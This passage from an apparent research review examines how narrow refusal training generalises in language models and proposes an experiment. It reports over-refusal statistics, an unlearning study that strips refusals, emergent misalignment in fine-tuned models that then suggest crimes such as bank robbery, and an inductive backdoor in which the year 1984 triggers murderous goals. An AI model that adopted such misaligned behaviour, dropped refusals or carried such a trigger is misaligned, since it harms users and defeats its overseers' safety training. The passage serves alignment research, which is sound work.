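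The edits were more selective between harmful and harmless requests. Llama refused 1% to 11% of harmless prompts after editing, compared with about 1% before, and Gemma's figures were similar. But the researchers had tuned the strength of each edit to keep this rate below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal advice. The unedited models also refused harmless prompts at almost the same rate in every category, which suggests that the categories shared one set of ordinary prompts instead of each having harmless prompts that closely resembled its harmful ones. The edits may have caused more refusals of such similar but harmless prompts than these figures show.

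Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusal relies on a shared part of the network instead of five separate mechanisms. Besides the leakage, they point to the overlap between the channels they selected for different categories. They measured it by dividing the number of channels that two selections have in common by the number that appear in either. If each selection were a random 20% of all channels, the expected overlap would be

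(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.36 ≈ 0.11

In Llama-3.1-8B the average was 0.57, so the selections clearly do overlap.

But the way the researchers selected the channels makes some overlap almost inevitable. In each comparison, they kept the harmful prompt the same and changed only the words after it, from the opening of a refusal to the opening of an answer. The method therefore finds channels that respond to the wording of a refusal, and the researchers used the same set of openings for every category. A model with a separate detector for each topic would probably show high overlap too, because all its detectors would produce the same few refusal sentences.

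A control experiment also weakens the case for one special location and suggests that edits in many places in these networks can strengthen refusal. In Gemma, refusals of harmful sexual requests rose from 8% to 71% when the researchers edited the lowest-ranked channels, and to 74% when they edited the highest-ranked ones. The choice of channels mattered more in Llama, where refusals of requests for legal advice rose from 4% to 19% with the lowest-ranked channels and to 43% with the highest-ranked.

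Training refusal in one domain did increase it in others, but a shared output step would explain this as well as a general trigger would. Llama and Gemma could already refuse, and training them to begin more replies with a refusal may have made that opening more likely after any request they represented as somewhat harmful.

### Refusals that stayed close to their training

Refusal training doesn't always spread to other domains, and some of the clearest failures involve questions that a model can't answer correctly. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguished two sources of hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. A model may invent a birthplace for an obscure person it has no information about, or, when it has a lot of information about a famous person, give a place with a strong but misleading link to them, such as Chicago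 for Barack Obama.

The researchers sorted the errors by blocking attention from the words that name the person or thing in question and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A large change means the answer depended on what the model associates with that name. They called errors with a large change associated hallucinations, and the rest unassociated hallucinations. In Llama-3-8B, they found 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 correct answers.

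They then trained the model to decline 1,000 of the prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones.

The 28% doesn't show that declining spread from one form of ignorance to another, because the model also declined 29.5% of the new prompts that it had originally answered correctly. It was no more likely to decline an associated error than a true answer. The model probably learned to decline when it had weak associations with the name, and sometimes applied this too widely.

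Training on associated errors instead worked badly even within that group. The model declined 33% of new prompts of the same kind and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. This fits the activations before training, where a probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. When the activations for a false answer and a true one are so similar, training the model to decline one and give the other pulls the same weights in opposite directions.

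These results don't show that narrow refusal training stays narrow without examples that discourage wider refusal. The training included 1,000 correct answers, which resemble the associated errors, so it actively discouraged refusal in similar cases. Del Pinal and colleagues' training probably had no comparable examples, because ordinary helpful examples rarely look like requests for a chemical weapon.

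Refusal can also depend on an instruction in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A quarter of the mathematics problems in the training data had no solution. After this training, Qwen3-4B, one of the models, recognised 74% to 78% of the unsolvable problems in a test set, up from 5.5%.

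In a further experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to decline when instructed to, and showed no sign of a general response to unanswerable questions.

The result is surprising because half the training prompts had no instruction either. One possible explanation is that the model never said "I don't know" without being told to. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces, so it would have had nothing to strengthen in those cases. Supervised training on written refusals doesn't have this limitation, so its effect might have spread further.

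The same study also reports that caution did spread. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the questions in a difficult test of long factual answers, and MiMo-7B declined about 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned to decline short questions. But the training also included questions with long answers, and it rewarded a long answer only if every claim in it was correct. A reply with no claims would apparently pass that check and incur only a small penalty for being uninformative. The models may therefore have learned to decline long-answer questions by training on them directly.

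### Removing refusal in one domain

If several domains share a trigger, weakening refusal in one might also weaken it in the others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested this in two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*). They reduced refusals either in cybersecurity or in a domain they call "safety", then measured refusals in seven domains. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

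| Test domain | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity reduced | Mistral, "safety" reduced | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity reduced | Qwen, "safety" reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| "Safety" | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
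| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

Reducing refusals in cybersecurity had fairly narrow effects. Refusals in the "safety" domain fell by 30 points in Mistral, but the other changes outside cybersecurity were about 10 points at most. Reducing "safety" refusals affected every domain. In Mistral, it lowered cybersecurity refusals to 10%, almost as low as when the researchers targeted cybersecurity itself.

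But the "safety" domain was broader than the cybersecurity domain. The cybersecurity prompts came from a single test collection. The "safety" prompts came from four general collections of harmful requests, which a language model had sorted into the seven domains, and the category may well have been a catch-all for harms that fit nowhere else. Training on varied harms should have broader effects than training on one subject, whether or not the model has a general trigger. The Qwen results are also hard to compare because the researchers changed all of the model's weights in the "safety" condition but trained only a smaller set of added weights for cybersecurity.

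The large fall in refusals of bias prompts may not be about harm. The prompts are questions about social groups, and many can't be answered from the information given. A model that stops declining them may just be guessing more often. Toxicity is a better indicator, and Mistral still refused 96.5% of toxicity prompts after losing most of its "safety" refusals, so it had not lost refusal completely.

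Mushtaq and colleagues also compared the domains' activations in the original models, at an early layer and the last token of the prompt. In Mistral, the main direction for "safety" was similar to the activations for all the other domains, while the main direction for cybersecurity was similar mostly to the activations for "safety". This matches the pattern of spread. But the match is weak evidence that shared representations caused the spread, because there are only two domains to compare and one is much more varied than the other.

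Similarity also can't explain why the effects were so lopsided. In Mistral, reducing "safety" refusals lowered cybersecurity refusals by 57 points, but reducing cybersecurity refusals lowered "safety" refusals by only 30. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the term K that links two prompts has the same size whichever one the model trains on. The lopsidedness must come from something else, such as the variety of the training prompts or how firmly the model refused prompts in each domain at the start.

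Adding examples of refusals from the other domains to the training data limited the spread of the drop in refusals. Mistral's refusal rate for cybersecurity returned to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate, and its rate for bias partially recovered, to 56.5%, while its rate for "safety" stayed low at 40.9%. The model can therefore learn to refuse less often in "safety" without doing so in cybersecurity, although refusals fell in both domains without the added examples.

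### Why neither breadth nor specificity settles the question

It is tempting to read broad effects as evidence for a general trigger and narrow effects as evidence against one. A small example shows why this doesn't work. Suppose that a model does have a general trigger g, which receives signals from topics A and B:

g = a·A + b·B

The model refuses when c·g is greater than 0.5. A request on topic A has A = 1 and B = 0, and a request on topic B has A = 0 and B = 1. If a, b and c all equal 1, the model refuses both requests.

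Suppose we now train the model to answer requests on topic A. The training could weaken topic A's connection to the trigger by lowering a to 0.4. Requests on A would then score 0.4 and the model would answer them, but it would still refuse requests on B, which would still score 1. If the training instead weakened the connection from the trigger to refusal by lowering c to 0.4, requests on both topics would score 0.4 and the model would answer both. The trigger is the same in each case, so whether the effect spreads to B depends on which connection the training weakens.

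Narrow training can also have broad effects in a model without a general trigger. Suppose the model has separate detectors for A and B, and refuses if either one exceeds a shared threshold of 0.5. Training it to answer requests on A could raise the threshold to 1.2, so that it also answers requests on B. Training it to refuse could instead lower the threshold and spread refusal to every topic that weakly activates either detector. This could explain the leakage in Kasliwal and colleagues' edited models.

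Del Pinal and colleagues' model refused almost nothing at the start, so lowering an existing threshold is a less natural explanation for their results. Of the training experiments, theirs is the best evidence that refusal can spread to a distant kind of harm. But a newly learned habit of raising moral objections would spread in the same way as a trigger for sensitive content. The test also had no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it can't show how carefully the model applies what it learned.

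The specific results are just as ambiguous. Qwen still refused 91% of "safety" prompts after it stopped refusing most cybersecurity ones. This could mean that cybersecurity has its own detector, or that the training disconnected cybersecurity from a general trigger that remained intact. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that a model can keep a representation of harm but lose its connection to refusal, though they didn't train on one domain and test on another. Mushtaq and colleagues did, but they compared the domains' activations only before training.

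## Why narrow training might produce a broad trigger, and how to test it

Del Pinal and colleagues trained a model on harassment alone, and it also gave far fewer harmful replies about chemical and biological weapons. They measured the model's replies, not its activations, so we don't know what inside the model made the effect spread. The best-developed ideas about this come from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

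Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy suggested robbing a bank, whereas the original model had suggested freelance work.

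Refusal training teaches something quite different, so these experiments can only suggest how a broad refusal trigger might arise. They point to three explanations: the training could reuse a representation the model already has, select a cautious persona, or change how the model processes tokens that every prompt contains.

### Reusing a representation from pretraining

Before any refusal training, a model may already have a general representation of whether a request is sensitive, regardless of topic. Training it to refuse requests about drugs could then connect either this representation or one specific to drugs to refusal. Connecting the general one may require a much smaller change to the weights.

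Suppose an activation has three numbers, for general sensitivity, drugs and fraud. A dangerous request about drugs is (3, 1, 0) and one about fraud is (3, 0, 1). Weights of (1, 0, 0), which use only general sensitivity, give the drug request a refusal score of 3. Weights of (0, 3, 0), which use only the drug number, give the same score but are three times as large. If training started with all weights at zero and repeated the update from the worked example on refusal training, the drug request would reach a score of 3 when the weights were (0.9, 0.3, 0). The fraud request would then score 2.7, although no training example mentioned fraud.

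The result depends on how large the general number is at the start. If the drug request were (1, 3, 0) and the fraud request (1, 0, 3), the same training would give (0.3, 0.9, 0), and the fraud request would score only 0.3. So if this explanation is right, refusal should spread most to requests for which the general representation was strong before training.

There is some evidence that broad solutions are easier to learn in emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found general misalignment much easier to reach than narrow misalignment on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. A narrower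 solution would have fitted the financial advice just as well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no clear case, and the differences between runs shrank as they tested more replies, which suggests that most of those differences were noise.

But changing the schedule gives a model no incentive to stay narrow, so this search could easily have missed a narrow solution.

Another result from the same study bears more directly on the prediction about earlier activations. Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' activations on test questions before the narrow training and measured how far each activation lay along 150 random directions. These measurements alone predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how well-behaved the replies were after training. Part of this may come from questions that invite bad answers from almost any model, since the trained models'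 scores also correlated with those of the pretrained model (about 0.30 on average). Random directions also don't show which property of a question mattered, so a probe for one named property, such as sensitivity, would be more informative.

Reinforcement learning experiments are another reason to take reuse seriously. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a reward for inaccurate advice or insecure code. A reward is a single number for each reply, so it carries much less information than a written example of bad behaviour. The model still became broadly misaligned, and the researchers suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, though that version still refused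 some. Narrow training can therefore have broad effects without earlier safety training.

### Selecting a cautious persona

Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining. OpenAI proposes predicting the effects of fine-tuning by asking what sort of person would do well at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who refuses every question about drugs might be a nervous professional who also won't discuss fraud, adds warnings to recipes and avoids giving opinions. If training made a model imitate such a person, refusal could spread to subjects that have little in common with drugs.

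Wang and colleagues found features that behave like this in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations, then fine-tuned copies of the chat model on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared the average activation of each of 2.1 million features on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.

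The feature that most strongly controls misalignment responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the researchers call it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models' replies showed no misalignment at that level.

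However, the toxic persona is only one of ten features the researchers selected that could steer misalignment. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, and the features produced different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. OpenAI also reports that subtracting the toxic persona nearly removed misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on wrong legal information. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made replies incoherent or cut them short.

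Similar features exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time by steering a single feature. Fine-tuning these models on bad behaviour also weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Refusal training might instead strengthen a feature for being a careful assistant, though Vetter and colleagues didn't test this.

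A persona is also a representation from pretraining, so it can be hard to distinguish from a representation of sensitive content. They differ in when they are active. A representation of sensitive content should be active when the user asks about drugs, but not when the user asks about pancakes. A persona is a representation of the speaker, so training should make a cautious persona more active even when the user asks about pancakes. The persona should also change replies that aren't refusals, for example by adding warnings.

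Wang and colleagues also found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed emergent misalignment from the model trained on insecure code. A similar number of correct answers about health left only 0.5% of replies misaligned, but the model retrained on health still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad change in behaviour therefore seems partly separable from the narrow habit that caused it. If refusal training worked the same way, about a hundred ordinary answers might stop a model refusing questions about fraud while it continued to refuse questions about drugs.

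Fine-tuning can even create a trigger that appears nowhere in the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model on goals that match the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training examples rather than memorising them.

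An inductive refusal trigger might not depend on how sensitive a question is at all. A model trained to refuse questions about drugs could learn to respond as if it worked for a pharmacy with strict lawyers. It might then refuse harmless questions about vitamins while answering questions about fraud. A test for a general trigger therefore needs both non-sensitive topics close to the training topic and sensitive topics far from it.

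### Attaching refusal to tokens that every prompt shares

Refusal could also spread without any representation of danger or character. The template tokens are the same in every chat prompt, so if training changes what the model computes at them, the change can affect the reply to any question. This is called the piggyback hypothesis. If the template contributes the same amount t to every activation, then the earlier dot product h₁ · h₂ contains t² for any two prompts, and a step towards refusing a drug question also raises the refusal score of a request for a pancake recipe.

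The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied the system prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each to show one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in every reply, and another was cheating on coding tests. They then tested each copy under other system prompts and measured how narrow the learned behaviour was:

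Δ = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under the other prompts)

A copy that mentions goblins in 90% of replies under its training prompt and 20% under other prompts has a Δ of 70 points. If it mentioned them in 85% of replies under other prompts, Δ would be 5 points and the behaviour would be broad.

To see which tokens the behaviour depended on, the researchers ran fine-tuned copies of the model and replaced their activations at one layer with the original model's, either at the system prompt tokens or at the shared template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Replacing activations at the template tokens removed more of the behaviour in copies where it was broad, while replacing them at the system prompt removed more in copies where it was narrow.

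We would expect this if broad behaviour is attached to shared tokens, but the activations at those tokens also contain information that attention has brought from the rest of the prompt, so a change there could still depend on what the user asked. Zhao and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of a default persona that influences the model under every system prompt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how different the activations under each system prompt were from those under the default. Training under more distant prompts tended to have narrower effects (correlation 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama).

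They also changed this distance directly. Before the main training, they trained a model to respond under a playful system prompt as it did under the default one. When they later trained a flattering behaviour, it was much broader, with Δ falling from 26.0 to 5.6 points. Training the model to respond under the playful prompt as it did under prompts for other characters moved it less far towards the default, and Δ fell only to 11–14 points.

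None of these experiments varied the topic, so they show how a behaviour spreads between system prompts, but not how it spreads between topics such as drugs and fraud. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's default persona, the behaviour stayed largely confined to its training prompt. This shows that a model can learn a narrow solution if the training rewards it, although general solutions may be easier to learn.

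If the training data includes ordinary questions with answers in the same template, a purely token-based trigger also raises the loss on all of them, because it pushes towards refusal whatever the question is about. The token explanation is therefore most plausible when refusals make up much of the data. It would not easily explain why a model refuses questions about fraud but answers questions about pancakes.

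### The nearest existing experiments

One way to test whether training reuses a concept is to make that concept unavailable while the model trains. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They used interpretability tools to identify directions for unwanted concepts, then removed those directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, without changing the training data. In an emergent misalignment experiment, this cut misaligned replies to about a tenth, and the model still learned its narrow task.

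The result is good evidence that the broad effect depended on those concepts, because the model could learn the narrow task without them. The experiment was on misalignment, but the same method could test whether the effects of narrow refusal training spread through a concept of sensitivity.

The closest study of refusal itself, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), compares training objectives. It used three methods to train each of three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second used training replies that began with written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. The third was ORPO, which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused, followed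 by the percentage of StrongREJECT prompts that drew a harmful reply.

| Model | Base model | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 / 65.5 | 59.6 / 34.3 | 42.8 / 6.7 | 34.4 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 / 72.1 | 36.0 / 31.0 | 0.8 / 7.9 | 31.6 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 / 33.3 | 62.4 / 7.4 | 24.0 / 4.3 | 32.0 / 3.8 |

In the most striking comparison, adding reasoning to the replies used to train Gemma reduced over-refusal from 36% to under 1% and also reduced harmful replies. The training requests were the same, so the difference came from the replies, as in Kim and Kim's experiments. Gemma also wrote out its reasoning at test time, so it could identify a question as harmless before answering.

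The training also moved every model's refusal direction away from that of its base model. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Narrow training might therefore create a somewhat new direction instead of only strengthening an old one, so an experiment should measure directions before and after training.

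The comparison with ORPO is less clean because ORPO needs paired replies, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. They detected over-refusal by searching for stock phrases. Between repeated runs of the same Gemma model, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. More importantly, their harmful prompts covered many kinds of harm, so the study can't show what training on one topic does.

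### A proposed experiment

The experiment below would combine these ideas to test how narrow refusal training spreads. It is a proposal, and it has no results yet.

The experiment should start with a model that almost never refuses. A base model may not be suitable, because pretraining text now contains many chatbot refusals. In the table above, Qwen's base model already refused 17% of harmless XSTest questions, while Gemma's refused 0.4%. One could train Gemma's base model on ordinary instructions with every refusal filtered out, much as Del Pinal and colleagues did with Mistral. Before the narrow training, researchers would measure how likely the model is to refuse each test prompt, including prompts it nearly always answers. The model may already be slightly more inclined to refuse a question about weapons than one about cooking, and training could amplify that inclination without creating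 a new trigger.

Researchers would first divide the sensitive topics into three groups. They could use weapons, hate speech and self-harm to train a probe that detects sensitive requests, drugs for refusal training, and fraud, sexual content and privacy for testing. They would train the probe on matched pairs of sensitive and ordinary requests, using the model's activations at the end of the user's text, before the template tokens. The probe would have to work on topics left out of its training data and do better than a classifier given only the words. Without such a probe, the experiment couldn't test whether refusal training reuses a general representation, although it could still measure how far refusal spreads.

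One copy of the model would be trained on 500 requests about drugs, each paired with a refusal, and 500 ordinary questions, each paired with an answer. A control copy would get the same training, except that 500 questions about gardening would replace the drug requests. Both copies would be trained on the same set of short refusals, which would vary in wording and give no reasons, because a fixed opening or a moral argument can itself make refusal spread to other topics.

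The gardening control matters because training a model to refuse requests on any one topic may make it refuse more requests on all topics. For a fair comparison, drugs and gardening should be equally narrow topics. The researchers could check this by measuring whether drug requests are as similar to one another in the original model's activations as gardening questions are.

A second version of the experiment would replace the ordinary questions with harmless lookalikes, such as questions about how a medicine works. The gardening copy would need an equally fine distinction, so it might refuse questions about vegetables but answer questions about flowers. The researchers would repeat both versions with several sensitive and several neutral training topics, because drugs or gardening could be unusual cases.

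**Measuring the spread.** Each model would answer new sensitive requests, harmless lookalikes on the same new topics, and neutral questions. A judge would read whole replies and count partial refusals and added warnings separately. Suppose the model trained on drugs refused 60% of new sensitive requests and 10% of neutral questions, while the gardening model refused 25% and 15%. These figures are invented, but they show how to calculate the part of the spread that is specific to sensitive training:

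(60 − 10) − (25 − 15) = 40 percentage points

Refusing everything more often would raise both figures in a bracket and cancel out.

A test of ordinary knowledge would show whether the model had become worse at answering in general. Son and colleagues saw this happen when they trained models to decline both unsafe requests and questions the models didn't know the answer to. Training for safety first substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while training for ignorance first preserved them.

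**Checking against the earlier probe score.** If training connects an existing representation to refusal, the probe's score from before training should predict which new requests the model refuses afterwards. A simple model of this is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·s + c·k + d·m

where p is the probability of refusal after training, s is the earlier probe score, k measures how similar the request is to the training prompts, and m is the original model's inclination to refuse. The reuse explanation predicts that b is clearly positive after training on drugs and close to zero after training on gardening. The comparison should also hold within a topic. Otherwise b might only reflect that fraud gets a higher score than cooking, and the two differ in much more than sensitivity.

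**Removing and adding the direction.** Next, the researchers would remove the probe's direction r from the trained model, only at the tokens of the user's text. As a control with an equal disturbance, they would subtract the same length along a random direction u:

x − (x · r)u

Changing activations along some directions may disrupt the model more than changing them along others, so the researchers should check that both changes affect the model's predictions on ordinary text by about the same amount.

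They would then add r to neutral questions in the model trained on drugs, the gardening model and the original, with random directions of the same strength as controls. If training on drugs has connected sensitivity to refusal, adding r should make only the model trained on drugs refuse a request for a pancake recipe. If the original model also refuses, the connection existed before training. The reply-inversion test would help check whether r changes how the model judges a request or just pushes it towards an apology.

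**Training without the concept.** The researchers would then repeat the training on drugs, removing r from the activations during training and restoring it for testing. They would train a second model with the equal disturbance instead. If the spread depends on r, the first model should still learn to refuse requests about drugs but refuse fewer requests about fraud than the second. The researchers would have to compare models that refuse drug requests equally often, because refusal will also spread less in a model that has learned less. If refusal still spreads without r, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may have learned from another representation of the same concept.

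**Separating the persona and token explanations.** Two small additions to the experiment would help. The researchers could briefly train the finished model on about a hundred ordinary answers about an unrelated subject, as in the experiments that reversed emergent misalignment. They could also test it in a different chat format, with other tokens before the reply. The table lists the predictions of each explanation, and of separate topic detectors, for a model trained on drug-related examples unless noted otherwise.

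| Measurement | Existing sensitive representation | Cautious persona | Shared tokens | Separate topic detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sensitive topics | Refusal rises | Refusal rises | Refusal rises | Little change |
| Harmless lookalikes on new topics | Refusal rises where the earlier probe score was high | Refusal rises somewhat, with more warnings | Refusal rises about as much as on neutral questions | Little change |
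| Neutral questions | Little change | Few refusals, but more warnings | Refusal rises | Little change |
| Training on gardening instead | Little spread to sensitive topics | May spread if the model learns to be unhelpful | Spreads as much as after training on drugs | Stays close to gardening |
| Earlier probe score | Predicts refusals within each topic | Predicts them if the persona avoids sensitive subjects | Doesn't predict them | Doesn't predict them on new topics |
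| Removing the direction from the user's text | Stops refusals on many sensitive topics | Stops some refusals, but warnings remain | Little effect | Little effect |
| Adding the direction to neutral questions | Causes refusals after training on drugs, but not on gardening | May cause refusals | Little effect | Little effect |
| Removing the concept during training | Spread shrinks, but the model still refuses drug requests | Much of the spread remains | Spread remains | No spread to reduce |
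| Brief training on unrelated answers | Most of the spread remains | Spread shrinks more than refusals about drugs | Spread shrinks | Little change |
| A different chat format | Spread remains | Most of the spread remains | Spread shrinks sharply | Little change |

The persona and sensitive representation explanations will be the hardest to tell apart. A model with a cautious persona must still recognise what to be cautious about, and it may use the same representation of sensitivity that the probe reads. Most of the rows about new topics and the probe would then look similar for both explanations. They should differ most in replies that aren't refusals and in the brief retraining, since training the model to answer questions about pancakes should do little to weaken a connection from sensitivity to refusal. One could also follow Wang and colleagues and look for features whose activity rises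 on neutral questions after training.

The results may well support more than one explanation. For example, refusal might rise slightly on all questions and much more on sensitive ones, and part of the extra rise on sensitive questions might remain when the concept is absent from training. Measuring the size of each effect would then be more useful than deciding which explanation is correct.

Sampling error within a topic should be a small problem, since a 50% refusal rate measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The number of topics is a bigger limit, because three new sensitive topics can't show whether a trigger covers sensitive content in general. But if the probe works on every new topic, and the model refuses nearly all drug requests but almost none about fraud, sexual content or privacy, then narrow training doesn't always turn a general representation of sensitivity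 into a general trigger.
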